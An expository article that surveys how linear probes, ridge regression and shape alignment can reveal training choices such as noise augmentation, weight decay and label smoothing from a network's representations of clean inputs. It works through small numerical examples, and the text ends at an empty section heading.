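# What neural representations encode about their training procedure, tested with linear probes

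## The question and the basic tools

Researchers can tell some things about how a neural network was trained from its internal responses. Take an image classifier, a program that labels photographs with words such as "cat" or "truck". Its makers may have added random noise to the training photographs, a common way to make a classifier less fragile. Suppose someone else has the finished classifier and a folder of unaltered test photographs, but no record of the training. Can that person work out how much noise the makers added, using only the numbers inside the classifier as it processes those photographs?

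In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) studied this question in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted a predictor on some of the networks and could use it to predict the noise level of others. Other researchers have used much the same tools to study different questions that sound almost identical.

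### Networks, activations and training choices

A neural network is a chain of functions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$$

where each $f^{(l)}$ is a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input. That number is the unit's activation. The activations of all the units in a chosen layer, in response to one input, are the network's representation of that input at that layer.

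With many inputs, one stacks these lists of numbers into a table, the representation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit. A layer of 512 units and a folder of 10,000 photographs give a matrix of 10,000 rows and 512 columns. (Layers in image networks often arrange their activations in grids. Researchers usually flatten the grids into one long row first.)

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside each layer that determine what it computes. A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, or the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Classifying the classifier* and also count the dataset and the network's architecture as hyperparameters. The term "training choice"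 is broader and covers anything the trainer fixes, including the order of the data. Even the random seed is a training choice. It is the number from which a computer generates the random elements of training, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

Data augmentation means randomly altering the training inputs while keeping their labels, since a tilted or grainy picture of a cat still shows a cat. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes Gaussian noise augmentation for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each image, the program draws a standard deviation σ between zero and some maximum, adds to every pixel an independent random number from a bell curve with that standard deviation, and clips the results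 to the range 0 to 1. The augmentation strength is the number that sets how large the alterations can get, here the maximum σ. In one experiment, He and colleagues used noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.04. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the strongest of these shifts a pixel by about ten levels, which makes the pictures only slightly grainy.

A clean input is one that the finished network receives without the alteration under study. Every network here receives the same unaltered photographs, even if it was trained on noisy ones, so any difference between two representation matrices has to come from the networks themselves. A difference in how the networks respond to noisy pictures would be less surprising, because training on noisy pictures would be expected to change that response.

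### Why accuracy cannot answer the question

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how it was trained, because many different training settings lead to nearly the same score. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained a large network, ResNet-200, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. It classified 78.6% of clean test images correctly with only the standard random flips and crops, and did the same with Cutout added, which blanks out a random square of each training image. Accuracy was 78.7% with Gaussian noise and with Patch Gaussian, which confines the noise to a random square. The four networks differed more on images with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions. Their error scores, on a scale where a smaller network with standard training gets 1, were 0.881 for the plain network, 0.874 with Cutout, 0.795 with Gaussian noise and 0.736 with Patch Gaussian.

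The tie on clean images is partly a result of how the researchers chose settings. For each method, they looked for the most robust setting that kept accuracy above a floor, which was 78.5% for this network. But people who train networks for practical use also discard settings that score badly, so the networks they keep have similar accuracy.

Noise does sometimes lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise reduced one network's accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%, so accuracy gives some evidence of noise there. But a drop in accuracy does not identify its cause. ResNet-50, a smaller ImageNet network, fell from 76.4% to 75.6% when the researchers trained it with noise, and to 74.9% when they used no noise and a heavier penalty on large weights. Someone who knew only these scores could easily conclude that the second network was the one trained with noise.

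D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found such predictors in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The predictors behaved differently on stress tests, even when their training runs differed only in random seed.

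Two networks with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, so a training choice could affect a network's representations even when it doesn't change accuracy. But if a new random seed is enough to make two networks differ, then a difference between one network trained with noise and one trained without it is very weak evidence that the noise had an effect. The difference can be attributed to the noise only if it recurs in the same form across many networks and varies with the amount of noise.

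### Linear probes

Researchers usually look for such regularities with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression fitted to predict some property from a network's representations. The network is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while the probe is fitted. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it.

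Their probe takes the activations $h$ of one layer and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

For each class, the probe multiplies every activation by a coefficient from $W$, adds up the results and adds a constant from $b$. The softmax function then turns these totals into probabilities that sum to one. The researcher adjusts only $W$ and $b$. This is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

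When Alain and Bengio used linear probes to predict the class of ImageNet photographs, the error fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last of the sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50. The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the earlier ones, because they work only from what the earlier layers pass on. The pixels already contain the class, but in a form that no weighted sum can extract, and the later layers make it easier to extract. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, and a failed probe does not show that the property is absent.

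A probe's success does not by itself show that training put the property in the representation, because random features can also be useful. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the layers lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random.

Alain and Bengio remark that one can fit probes to labels other than the classes the network learned to recognise, and so test for information about any factor. They also warn about overfitting. Some early layers of the image network Inception v3 have a few million activations, and a probe with that many coefficients may memorise its training data, which would make the measurement meaningless. They reduced the number of activations, for instance by keeping a random subset of 1,000. The other precaution is to score the probe on data not used to fit it. A property is decodable when a probe predicts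 it better than chance on such data.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers have used probes to answer three questions about data processing or training history, and a paper's title does not always make clear which one the paper addresses.

*What happened to this input?* A researcher shows one trained network many images, some of them altered. Each data point is an image, labeled with its alteration. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) used labels such as the amount of JPEG compression, which had six possible values. For some networks, a linear classifier picked the right value more than 80% of the time. *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?* (Yan and Huang, 2020) also tests for alterations to the input, although its title suggests a study of how training with augmentation affects a network. Yan and Huang took networks that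 others had trained, altered the same image in two different ways, and fitted a linear layer to predict which version had, say, the higher contrast, so each data point is a pair of images. The experiment does not depend on whether the network was trained with changes of contrast.

When the question is how a network was trained, each data point is a whole trained network and the label is a hyperparameter. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 networks with randomly drawn settings, then fitted classifiers to predict hyperparameters from the weights, such as which optimizer was used or whether augmentation was used. The question about noise and clean photographs is of the same kind, but the evidence is activations instead of weights.

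Probes can also test whether a network's representations encode when, or how often, it trained on an item. The data points are again inputs to one fixed network, but the label comes from the training history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a language model in six successive stages on facts about people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Each data point is an alias in a test question, and its label is the stage at which the model learned about that alias. A linear probe distinguished aliases of the first stage from aliases of the last with over 90% accuracy, on aliases not used to train the probe. In a model that had skipped the six stages, accuracy was no better than chance, so the aliases themselves did not reveal the stage. The amount of training also had an effect. When one stage lasted fifteen passes over the data and the others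 lasted five, its aliases moved further towards the "recent" end.

The three questions rely on two kinds of probe. In an input-level probe, each data point is one input shown to one fixed network, while in a network-level probe it is a whole trained network. The invented data below illustrate both, using a layer with two units and a folder with two photographs.

| Kind of probe | Network | Input | Activations | Label |
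|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level | A | Cat, clean | 0.2, 1.1 | Noise in this image: 0.00 |
| Input-level | A | Cat, noisy | 0.5, 0.9 | Noise in this image: 0.04 |
| Input-level | A | Truck, clean | 0.7, 0.3 | Noise in this image: 0.00 |
| Input-level | A | Truck, noisy | 0.9, 0.2 | Noise in this image: 0.04 |
| Network-level | A | Cat and truck, both clean | 0.2, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 | Noise in training: 0.01 |
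| Network-level | B | Cat and truck, both clean | 0.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 | Noise in training: 0.02 |
| Network-level | C | Cat and truck, both clean | 0.6, 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 | Noise in training: 0.03 |
| Network-level | D | Cat and truck, both clean | 0.8, 1.1, 0.5, 0.4 | Noise in training: 0.04 |

Each row in the upper half represents a different image passed through the same network. No probe fitted to those four rows could learn anything about training noise, because the network was trained with 0.01 in every case. Each row in the lower half represents a different network, with its entire representation matrix for the same set of images flattened into a single data point. Network-level data therefore takes a lot of compute to collect, since each new row requires a full training run. Ten thousand more photographs would add ten thousand rows to the upper half but only more columns to the lower half.

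### Ridge regression

The data for a network-level probe thus has few rows and many columns. A representation matrix of 10,000 photographs by 1,000 units has ten million entries, while a study may have a few dozen networks. Ordinary linear regression, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error, fails here because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly and there is no basis for choosing among them.

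Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Let $x_i$ be the flattened activations of network $i$ and $y_i$ its training noise. Ridge regression chooses the constant $b$ and the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - b - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero, and since the constant $b$ carries no penalty, an extremely heavy penalty leaves a probe that predicts the average noise level for every network. If one first subtracts the average from every column of the data matrix $X$ and from the labels $y$, the solution is

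$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any positive $\lambda$ the inverse exists and the answer is unique, however many columns there are. The result does depend on the units of measurement, so the usual practice, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes, is to bring all columns to a common scale beforehand.

A small example uses the lower half of the table and only the first activation, which rises from 0.2 in network A to 0.8 in network D and is left on its original scale. Ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 0.05 and predicts a training noise of exactly 0.040 for network D. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the coefficient drops to 0.04 and the prediction drops to 0.037, closer to the average of 0.025.

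Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, explained why a penalty that worsens the fit can improve the estimated coefficients. When columns are strongly correlated, ordinary regression tends to produce huge coefficients that change greatly with small errors in the data. The penalty introduces some bias but makes the coefficients more stable, and Hoerl and Kennard proved that, wherever ordinary regression has a unique solution, some positive penalty brings the estimated coefficients closer on average to the true ones. The penalty shrinks coefficients mildly along directions in which the data points differ a lot and severely along directions in which they hardly differ. In a network-level probe, a strong, shared effect of training noise therefore survives the penalty, while a faint one may disappear along with the quirks of individual networks.

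Even with the penalty, only predictions for networks left out of the fit count as evidence. With millions of columns and a few dozen rows, a lightly penalised regression can reproduce almost any set of labels, including noise levels assigned to the networks at random. The regression also assumes that a column means the same thing in every row. That is true of the invented table, but in real networks, unit 1 of network A and unit 1 of network B may be unrelated. He and colleagues had to rotate the representations into a common orientation before their regression could predict the noise.

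## How a training choice changes responses to clean inputs

People often explain data augmentation by saying that a network trained on many altered versions of a picture ends up responding to all of them alike. He et al. point out that this does not explain how the network's responses to clean pictures change, especially when the alterations are so strong that the training pictures no longer resemble clean ones.

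Noise during training can leave a trace in a network's responses to clean inputs because the trained network applies the same weights to every input. If the noise changes which weights give the lowest error, it also changes those responses. For a linear model, the size of this change can be calculated.

### Noise in a linear model

Take a model that predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Each time an input comes up in training, the program adds a fresh random vector $\varepsilon$ to it. The components of $\varepsilon$ are independent, average zero and have variance $s^2$. Averaged over the noise, the squared error on one example is

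$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - w^\top (x+\varepsilon))^2 = (y - w^\top x)^2 - 2\,(y - w^\top x)\,\mathbb{E}[w^\top \varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[(w^\top \varepsilon)^2]$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. The last term equals $s^2|w|^2$, where $|w|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Over $n$ training examples, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + n s^2 |w|^2$$

This is ridge regression on the clean inputs with penalty $\lambda = n s^2$. Training on noisy inputs therefore gives the same weights as this regression, if it runs long enough to average over the noise.

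As with any ridge penalty, the weights shrink most on features that vary little. Suppose the input features are centred and uncorrelated, and feature $j$ has variance $v_j$. If ordinary regression would give it the weight $\beta_j$, the ridge solution is

$$w_j = \beta_j \, \frac{v_j}{v_j + s^2}$$

When $v_j$ is small compared with $s^2$, a large weight would mainly carry noise into the prediction.

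For example, let a strong feature have variance 4 and a weak one variance 0.25, and let both have a weight of 1 without noise. The trained model then receives two clean inputs. The first is 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the weak one, and the second is the reverse.

| Noise variance in training | Response to the strong feature | Response to the weak feature | Weak divided by strong |
|---|---|---|---|
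| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Now suppose that someone multiplies all the responses by an unknown constant. Neither response is informative by itself any more, but the ratio $r$ is unchanged, and the noise variance follows from it:

$$s^2 = \frac{4(1-r)}{16r-1}$$

A ratio of 0.25 gives a noise variance of exactly 1, although both inputs were clean.

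The calculation requires features with different variances. Otherwise, noise shrinks all responses by the same factor, and removing the overall scale also removes the trace. The calculation also requires knowing how the model would have responded without noise, which a network-level probe learns from other networks whose noise levels are known.

### Why weight decay leaves the same trace

Weight decay is a penalty on squared weights that trainers often add deliberately. If it contributes $n\mu|w|^2$ to the error, the shrinkage factor becomes

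$$\frac{v_j}{v_j + s^2 + \mu}$$

The noise variance and the weight decay $\mu$ affect the weights only through their sum. Noise of variance 1 without weight decay gives responses of 0.80 and 0.20. Noise of variance 0.25 with $\mu = 0.75$ gives the same responses, and so does $\mu = 1$ with no noise. The three models have identical weights, so they respond identically to every input, clean or noisy, and no probe could distinguish them. A probe that predicts noise variance well among networks with equal weight decay may therefore be detecting the sum.

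The effect of this noise is indistinguishable from that of uniform weight decay only because the noise is equally strong in all features. If the trainer added noise to the weak feature alone, only that feature's weight would shrink, and uniform weight decay could not produce that pattern.

Even the training data does not help to separate the two. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how someone who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the finished weights can calculate the strength of the penalty. Training looks for weights at which the total error is at a minimum, and at a minimum the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, is zero. Let $b$ be the gradient of the prediction error and $a$ the gradient of the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. Then $b + \lambda a = 0$. This gives one equation per weight and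 only one unknown, so Wang and Gong solve for it by least squares:

$$\hat{\lambda} = -\frac{a^\top b}{a^\top a}$$

We can test the estimate on the linear example. With 100 training examples, only the strong feature, and noise of variance 1, the weight is 0.8. The squared inputs and the products of inputs and targets each sum to 400. Leaving out a factor of 2 that cancels, $b = 400 \times 0.8 - 400 = -80$ and $a = 0.8$. The estimate is 100, which equals $n s^2$. If training also used weight decay, the same calculation would give $n(s^2 + \mu)$, so finding either $s^2$ or $\mu$ would require knowing the other.

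Wang and Gong proved that the method is exact when the weights are at a minimum, and that near a minimum its error grows in proportion to the distance from it. In their regression experiments the relative error was below 0.0001. Rounding the weights to one decimal raised the error for ridge regression on a diabetes dataset by a factor of about $10^{11}$, so the method could recover the setting only because the weights were known so precisely. The method also worked on small three-layer neural networks. It does not cover settings such as the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per training step) or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Wang and Gong add that if two different algorithms produce the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights which one the trainer used.

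### Nonlinear networks

For a network with curved responses, the averaging is no longer exact. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, approximated the network's response to a slightly noisy input by its value, slope and curvature at the clean input. With squared error, the noise again adds a penalty proportional to $s^2$. One part of it depends on the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The other multiplies the curvature by the difference between output and target. Bishop showed that the curvature part vanishes at the minimum, to the order of the approximation, because the best possible output is the average target for that input and the differences cancel. With outputs $y_k$ and inputs $x_i$, what remains is

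$$\frac{s^2}{2} \int \sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 p(x)\, dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of clean inputs. Noise makes the network flatter around clean inputs. In a linear model the slopes are the weights and there is no curvature, so the formula reduces to the ridge penalty. (Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties of this type.) The result requires small noise, a large dataset, and a network flexible enough to come close to the best possible output.

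Bishop also worked out how far the weights move. Starting from the minimum without noise, the shift is approximately

$$\Delta w = -s^2 H^{-1} \nabla_w R$$

where $R$ is the slope penalty without its factor $s^2$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the original error. Doubling the noise variance doubles the shift and leaves its direction unchanged. The responses to clean inputs should then also move along a nearly straight line, which is the kind of change a linear probe can pick up. The linear example shows how quickly this breaks down. For the weak feature, the approximation predicts a response of $1 - s^2/0.25$. At a noise variance of 0.01 that is 0.960, against a true value of 0.962. At a variance of 1 it is −3, against a true value of 0.20.

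Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, write that when the noise is not small, the network in effect learns a version of the target function blurred by the noise. Averaging the noise out, they add, takes many more presentations of the examples. Suppose the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary, and the training inputs lie evenly on both sides. For a clean input half a unit beyond the boundary, the best output is 0.98 if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.69 if the standard deviation was 1. Both outputs lead to the same classification, so accuracy on clean inputs is the same even though the responses differ.

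Noise and weight decay affect a network differently when it trains with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, which is based on the probability assigned to the correct class. Bishop derived a slope penalty for this case too. For an output unit that turns a total $a$ into a probability $y$, one can rewrite it as a penalty on the squared slopes of $a$, weighted by $y(1-y)$. This weight is 0.25 where $y$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 where $y$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so noise flattens the network mostly near the boundaries between classes. Weight decay depends only on the weights, not on where the inputs lie. The two settings may therefore leave distinguishable traces in a real classifier, but experiments would have to show how distinguishable they are. Bishop's technical report of the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), found close similarities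 between explicit penalties, training with noise and early stopping, which means ending training before the error reaches its minimum, so the effects of early stopping could also be mistaken for those of noise.

### Rotations, crops and other alterations

Most augmentation is not independent noise. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, treated alterations in general, for a model that first converts each input into a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ and then learns a weighted sum of them. Let $t$ be a randomly altered version of $x$, and let $\psi(x)$ be the average of $\phi(t)$ over all alterations. The average error on altered versions of $x$ is approximately

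$$\ell\big(w^\top \psi(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \ell''\big(w^\top \psi(x)\big)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(w^\top (\phi(t) - \psi(x))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the error as a function of the output and $\ell''$ is its second derivative. In the first term, the average features take the place of the clean ones. The second penalises weights that make the output vary from one altered version to another.

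When noise is added and the features are the raw inputs, the average features equal the clean input and the second term is $s^2|w|^2$, which is the ridge result again. Averaging a picture over many small rotations blurs it, and the penalty falls on weights that respond to the changes a rotation makes. Rotation should therefore leave a different pattern from noise or uniform weight decay.

The approximation assumes a smooth, convex error and alterations that change the features only slightly. Dao and colleagues tested it with rotations, crops and blur on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Using both terms was more accurate than using either alone. On MNIST, adding the first term to the second reduced disagreement with the predictions of a model trained with actual augmentation by a factor of six to nine. In LeNet, a small image network that learns its own features, the first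 term alone gave almost the same result as no augmentation, and they suggest the variance penalty may dominate in such networks. They state that the theory does not hold exactly for deep networks, because their error is not convex.

### When hidden layers change

This theory does not directly address hidden representations. If the features are fixed in advance, augmentation can change only the weights that read them out, and $\phi(x)$ for a clean input stays the same. Augmentation can leave a trace in a hidden layer only if training changes the features themselves.

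How much it does so depends partly on how the trainer sets up the run. Researchers call learning "lazy" when a network fits its task while its internal features hardly change, and "rich" when it develops features suited to the task. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, moved networks between these regimes with a scale factor, set before training, that makes the hidden layers learn faster or slower relative to the last layer. Accuracy rises during training in both regimes. To compare the representations of test inputs, the researchers treated the responses to each class as a cloud of points. They measured its radius $R$, the spread relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin, and its dimension $D$, roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. The capacity, which measures how easily a linear classifier can separate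 the clouds, is approximately

$$\frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

Clouds with different shapes can have the same capacity. Clouds with radius 1 and dimension 10 have a capacity of 0.2, and so do clouds with radius 0.5 and dimension 25. Chou and colleagues found such a case in recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. They trained the networks on decision tasks from neuroscience and varied the rank of the initial weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in it. After ten thousand training steps, all the networks had about the same capacity, but the clouds in those that started with low rank still had a larger radius and a smaller dimension.

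In two-layer networks, moving from lazy to richer learning at first shrank both radius and dimension. With still richer learning, the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. Two different scale factors could therefore produce the same radius, so measuring the radius alone can mislead.

### Label smoothing

The clearest picture of a training choice in a hidden layer comes from label smoothing, which alters the labels and leaves the images alone. Normally the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ and $K$ classes replaces each target $y_k$ with

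$$y_k(1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. With ordinary labels, the error keeps falling as the gap grows between the correct class's logit and the others, where logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities. With smoothed labels, the error is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by exactly $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, about 4.5. This ideal gap depends on the strength of the smoothing, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ it is about 3.7.

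Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain how label smoothing affects the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. Each class has a template, the weights that produce its logit, and a higher logit roughly means that the activations are closer to that template. Smoothing therefore pulls each example towards its own template and keeps it equally far from all the others. They projected the activations for three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cars and birds, onto the plane through their templates. A network trained with ordinary labels had broad clusters. With smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the clusters were tight and formed a regular triangle. Accuracy was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

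The effect was weaker on images outside the training set. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, one cluster was very tight for training images but spread towards the centre for validation images. A study that used training images would therefore risk overstating the strength of the trace. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tighter clusters with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and reported that the clusters of similar classes also move further apart.

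Label smoothing also removes information. Müller and colleagues trained student networks to imitate the outputs of teacher networks on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The researchers attribute the student's worse result to the tight clusters, which no longer show how much a particular image resembles the other classes.

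Label smoothing is nearly equivalent to random label noise, much as input noise is to weight decay. If the trainer replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels with classes drawn at random, the average cross-entropy exactly equals that of smoothing. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) compared smoothed and randomly wrong labels on handwritten digits. Both led to sparser representations, in which fewer units are active for a given image, but wrong labels had the stronger effect. Training methods with the same average cross-entropy may therefore produce different networks, because the randomness of the training steps can also affect what the network learns.

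### Learning rate, optimizer, batch size and weight decay

Recent work has also examined training settings that alter neither inputs nor labels. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it reaches it. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four levels of weight decay, two optimizers and three random seeds. All the networks correctly classified over 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images, but they differed widely in how well a linear probe on their representations could learn new classes. The dimension of the clouds of points that the original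 classes formed in the representations predicted these differences better than accuracy did.

The same measurement also differed between published networks. The PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for a small RegNet, each from a different training recipe. The newer set is more accurate, at 80.9% against 78.0%, but its class clouds have a dimension of 8.6 instead of 11.1, and a probe for types of aircraft reaches 26% instead of 43%. The recipes differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate which change was responsible. The researchers did not try to predict the training settings from the geometry.

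Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small language models to look for the effects of individual training settings (*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, 2026). They examined the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment. Their main measure was effective rank, which is high when the matrix uses many directions about equally. Among models of the same size with nearly the same error, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised it, while the learning rate made little difference.

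The linear example does not fully carry over to these language models. In ridge regression, a penalty suppresses weak directions and leaves a few strong ones, whereas in these models more weight decay kept more directions in use. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that weight decay counteracts very uneven updates from common and rare words. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) also describes weight decay as acting through several mechanisms at once. Different training settings can have similar effects. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), a small language-model-type network memorised the connections of a graph. Adding either weight decay or dropout made the network's internal map of the graph more orderly, although the dropout run also used a higher learning rate.

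In the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, the effective rank of the last layer's activations varied much less than that of the unembedding matrix. A training choice that leaves a trace in the weights may therefore leave a weaker one in the responses. But effective rank reduces a whole table of activations to one number, so a probe that uses every entry could find differences that effective rank doesn't capture.

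Some evidence suggests that training choices matter less than these studies indicate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews findings that large models tend to learn similar representations even from different random seeds, and sometimes from different data or with different architectures. It lists the sense in which they are similar as an open problem. Representations can be highly similar and still carry a trace of the training choice that a probe can read. In the linear example, the responses are 1 and 1 after training without noise, and 0.94 and 0.50 after training with noise of variance 0.25. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale and has a maximum of 1. It is 0.96 for these two pairs, even though one response has fallen by half.

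## Aligning separately trained networks before probing

A network-level probe applies the same coefficient to unit 17 of every network, but that unit usually responds to different things in separately trained networks. Swapping units 17 and 40 of one layer in a trained network, along with the weights into and out of them, swaps two columns of its representation matrix without changing the function it computes. The units of a 512-unit layer can be ordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways, and nothing in training favours any one of them.

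Networks can also differ in more than the order of their units. One network may have one unit that responds to fur and a second that responds to wheels, while in another network both corresponding units respond to mixtures of the two. Reordering the units cannot turn one representation into the other, but a rotation might.

### The procedure

To get around this, researchers borrow a theory of shape that goes back to the statistician David Kendall. The textbook chapter *Shape Space and Distances* defines the shape of a set of points as the geometrical information that stays the same when the set is moved, rotated or uniformly rescaled. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), Williams, Kornblith and colleagues applied this theory to neural networks. They treat each input as a point whose coordinates are the activations it produces.

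The researcher shows the same $M$ inputs to every network in the same order, which gives network $i$ a representation matrix $X_i$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. Next comes centring, which means subtracting from each column its average over the inputs. The researcher then divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries:

$$Z_i = \frac{C X_i}{\|C X_i\|_F}, \qquad C = I - \frac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

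Multiplying by $C$ does the centring. Kendall called the result a pre-shape, because it still has an orientation.

To remove the orientation, one picks a reference network with pre-shape $Z_0$ and looks for the rotation or reflection $O$ that brings $Z_i O$ as close as possible to $Z_0$. Both matrices have norm 1, so

$$\|Z_0 - Z_i O\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(Z_0^\top Z_i O)$$

and the closest match is the one with the largest trace. The matrix $Z_0^\top Z_i$ records how strongly each unit of the reference varies together with each unit of network $i$. A singular value decomposition splits it into two orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections) $U$ and $V$, and a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ of non-negative numbers $\sigma_k$, the singular values:

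$$Z_0^\top Z_i = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The trace then equals $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma W)$ with $W = V^\top O U$. Since $W$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when $W$ is the identity matrix. The best choice is therefore $O = V U^\top$, and the largest trace is the sum of the singular values. The shape distance is the angle that remains after this alignment:

$$\rho(X_0, X_i) = \arccos\Big(\sum_k \sigma_k\Big)$$

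The angle between two shapes ranges from 0 degrees, when they are identical, to 90 degrees. The last step is to concatenate the rows of $Z_i O$, which represents each network as a single vector of $MN$ numbers that ridge regression can take as input.

Textbook shape theory allows only rotations, so a left hand and a right hand have different shapes. Williams et al. and He et al. also allow reflections, which are necessary for comparing neural networks because swapping two units is a reflection.

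The choice of reference affects the result. The angle between a network's vector and the reference's vector equals their shape distance, but the angle between two other networks' vectors can be larger than their shape distance, because the procedure has not aligned them with each other. He and colleagues use the network trained without augmentation as the reference. They describe the regression as a first-order approximation to regression in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the curved space of shapes at the reference. The approximation should be most accurate for networks whose shapes are close to the reference's.

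### A worked example

Suppose networks A and B each have two units and process four images.

| Image | A | B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled and aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0) | (0.63, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.50, 0) | (−0.63, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.50) | (0, 0.32) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, −0.50) | (0, −0.32) |

All columns already average zero. The Frobenius norms are 2 for A and 1.58 for B. Without alignment, the two networks look unrelated because whenever a unit of A responds to an image, the unit of B with the same number is silent. The trace is therefore zero and the angle is 90 degrees.

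With A as the reference, the matrix to decompose is

$$Z_A^\top Z_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.632 \\ -0.316 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 0.632 and 0.316. They add up to 0.949, and the angle with that cosine is 18.4 degrees. The best alignment rotates B a quarter turn clockwise, which puts all four images on the same axes as in A.

The remaining 18.4 degrees come from a difference in shape. B places images 3 and 4 half as far from the centre as images 1 and 2, while A places all four equally far. Training noise can cause this kind of difference, as it did between the weak and strong features of the linear model. Alignment removes the accidental quarter turn but keeps the difference in shape, which could carry information about training.

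### Why rotations and not something looser

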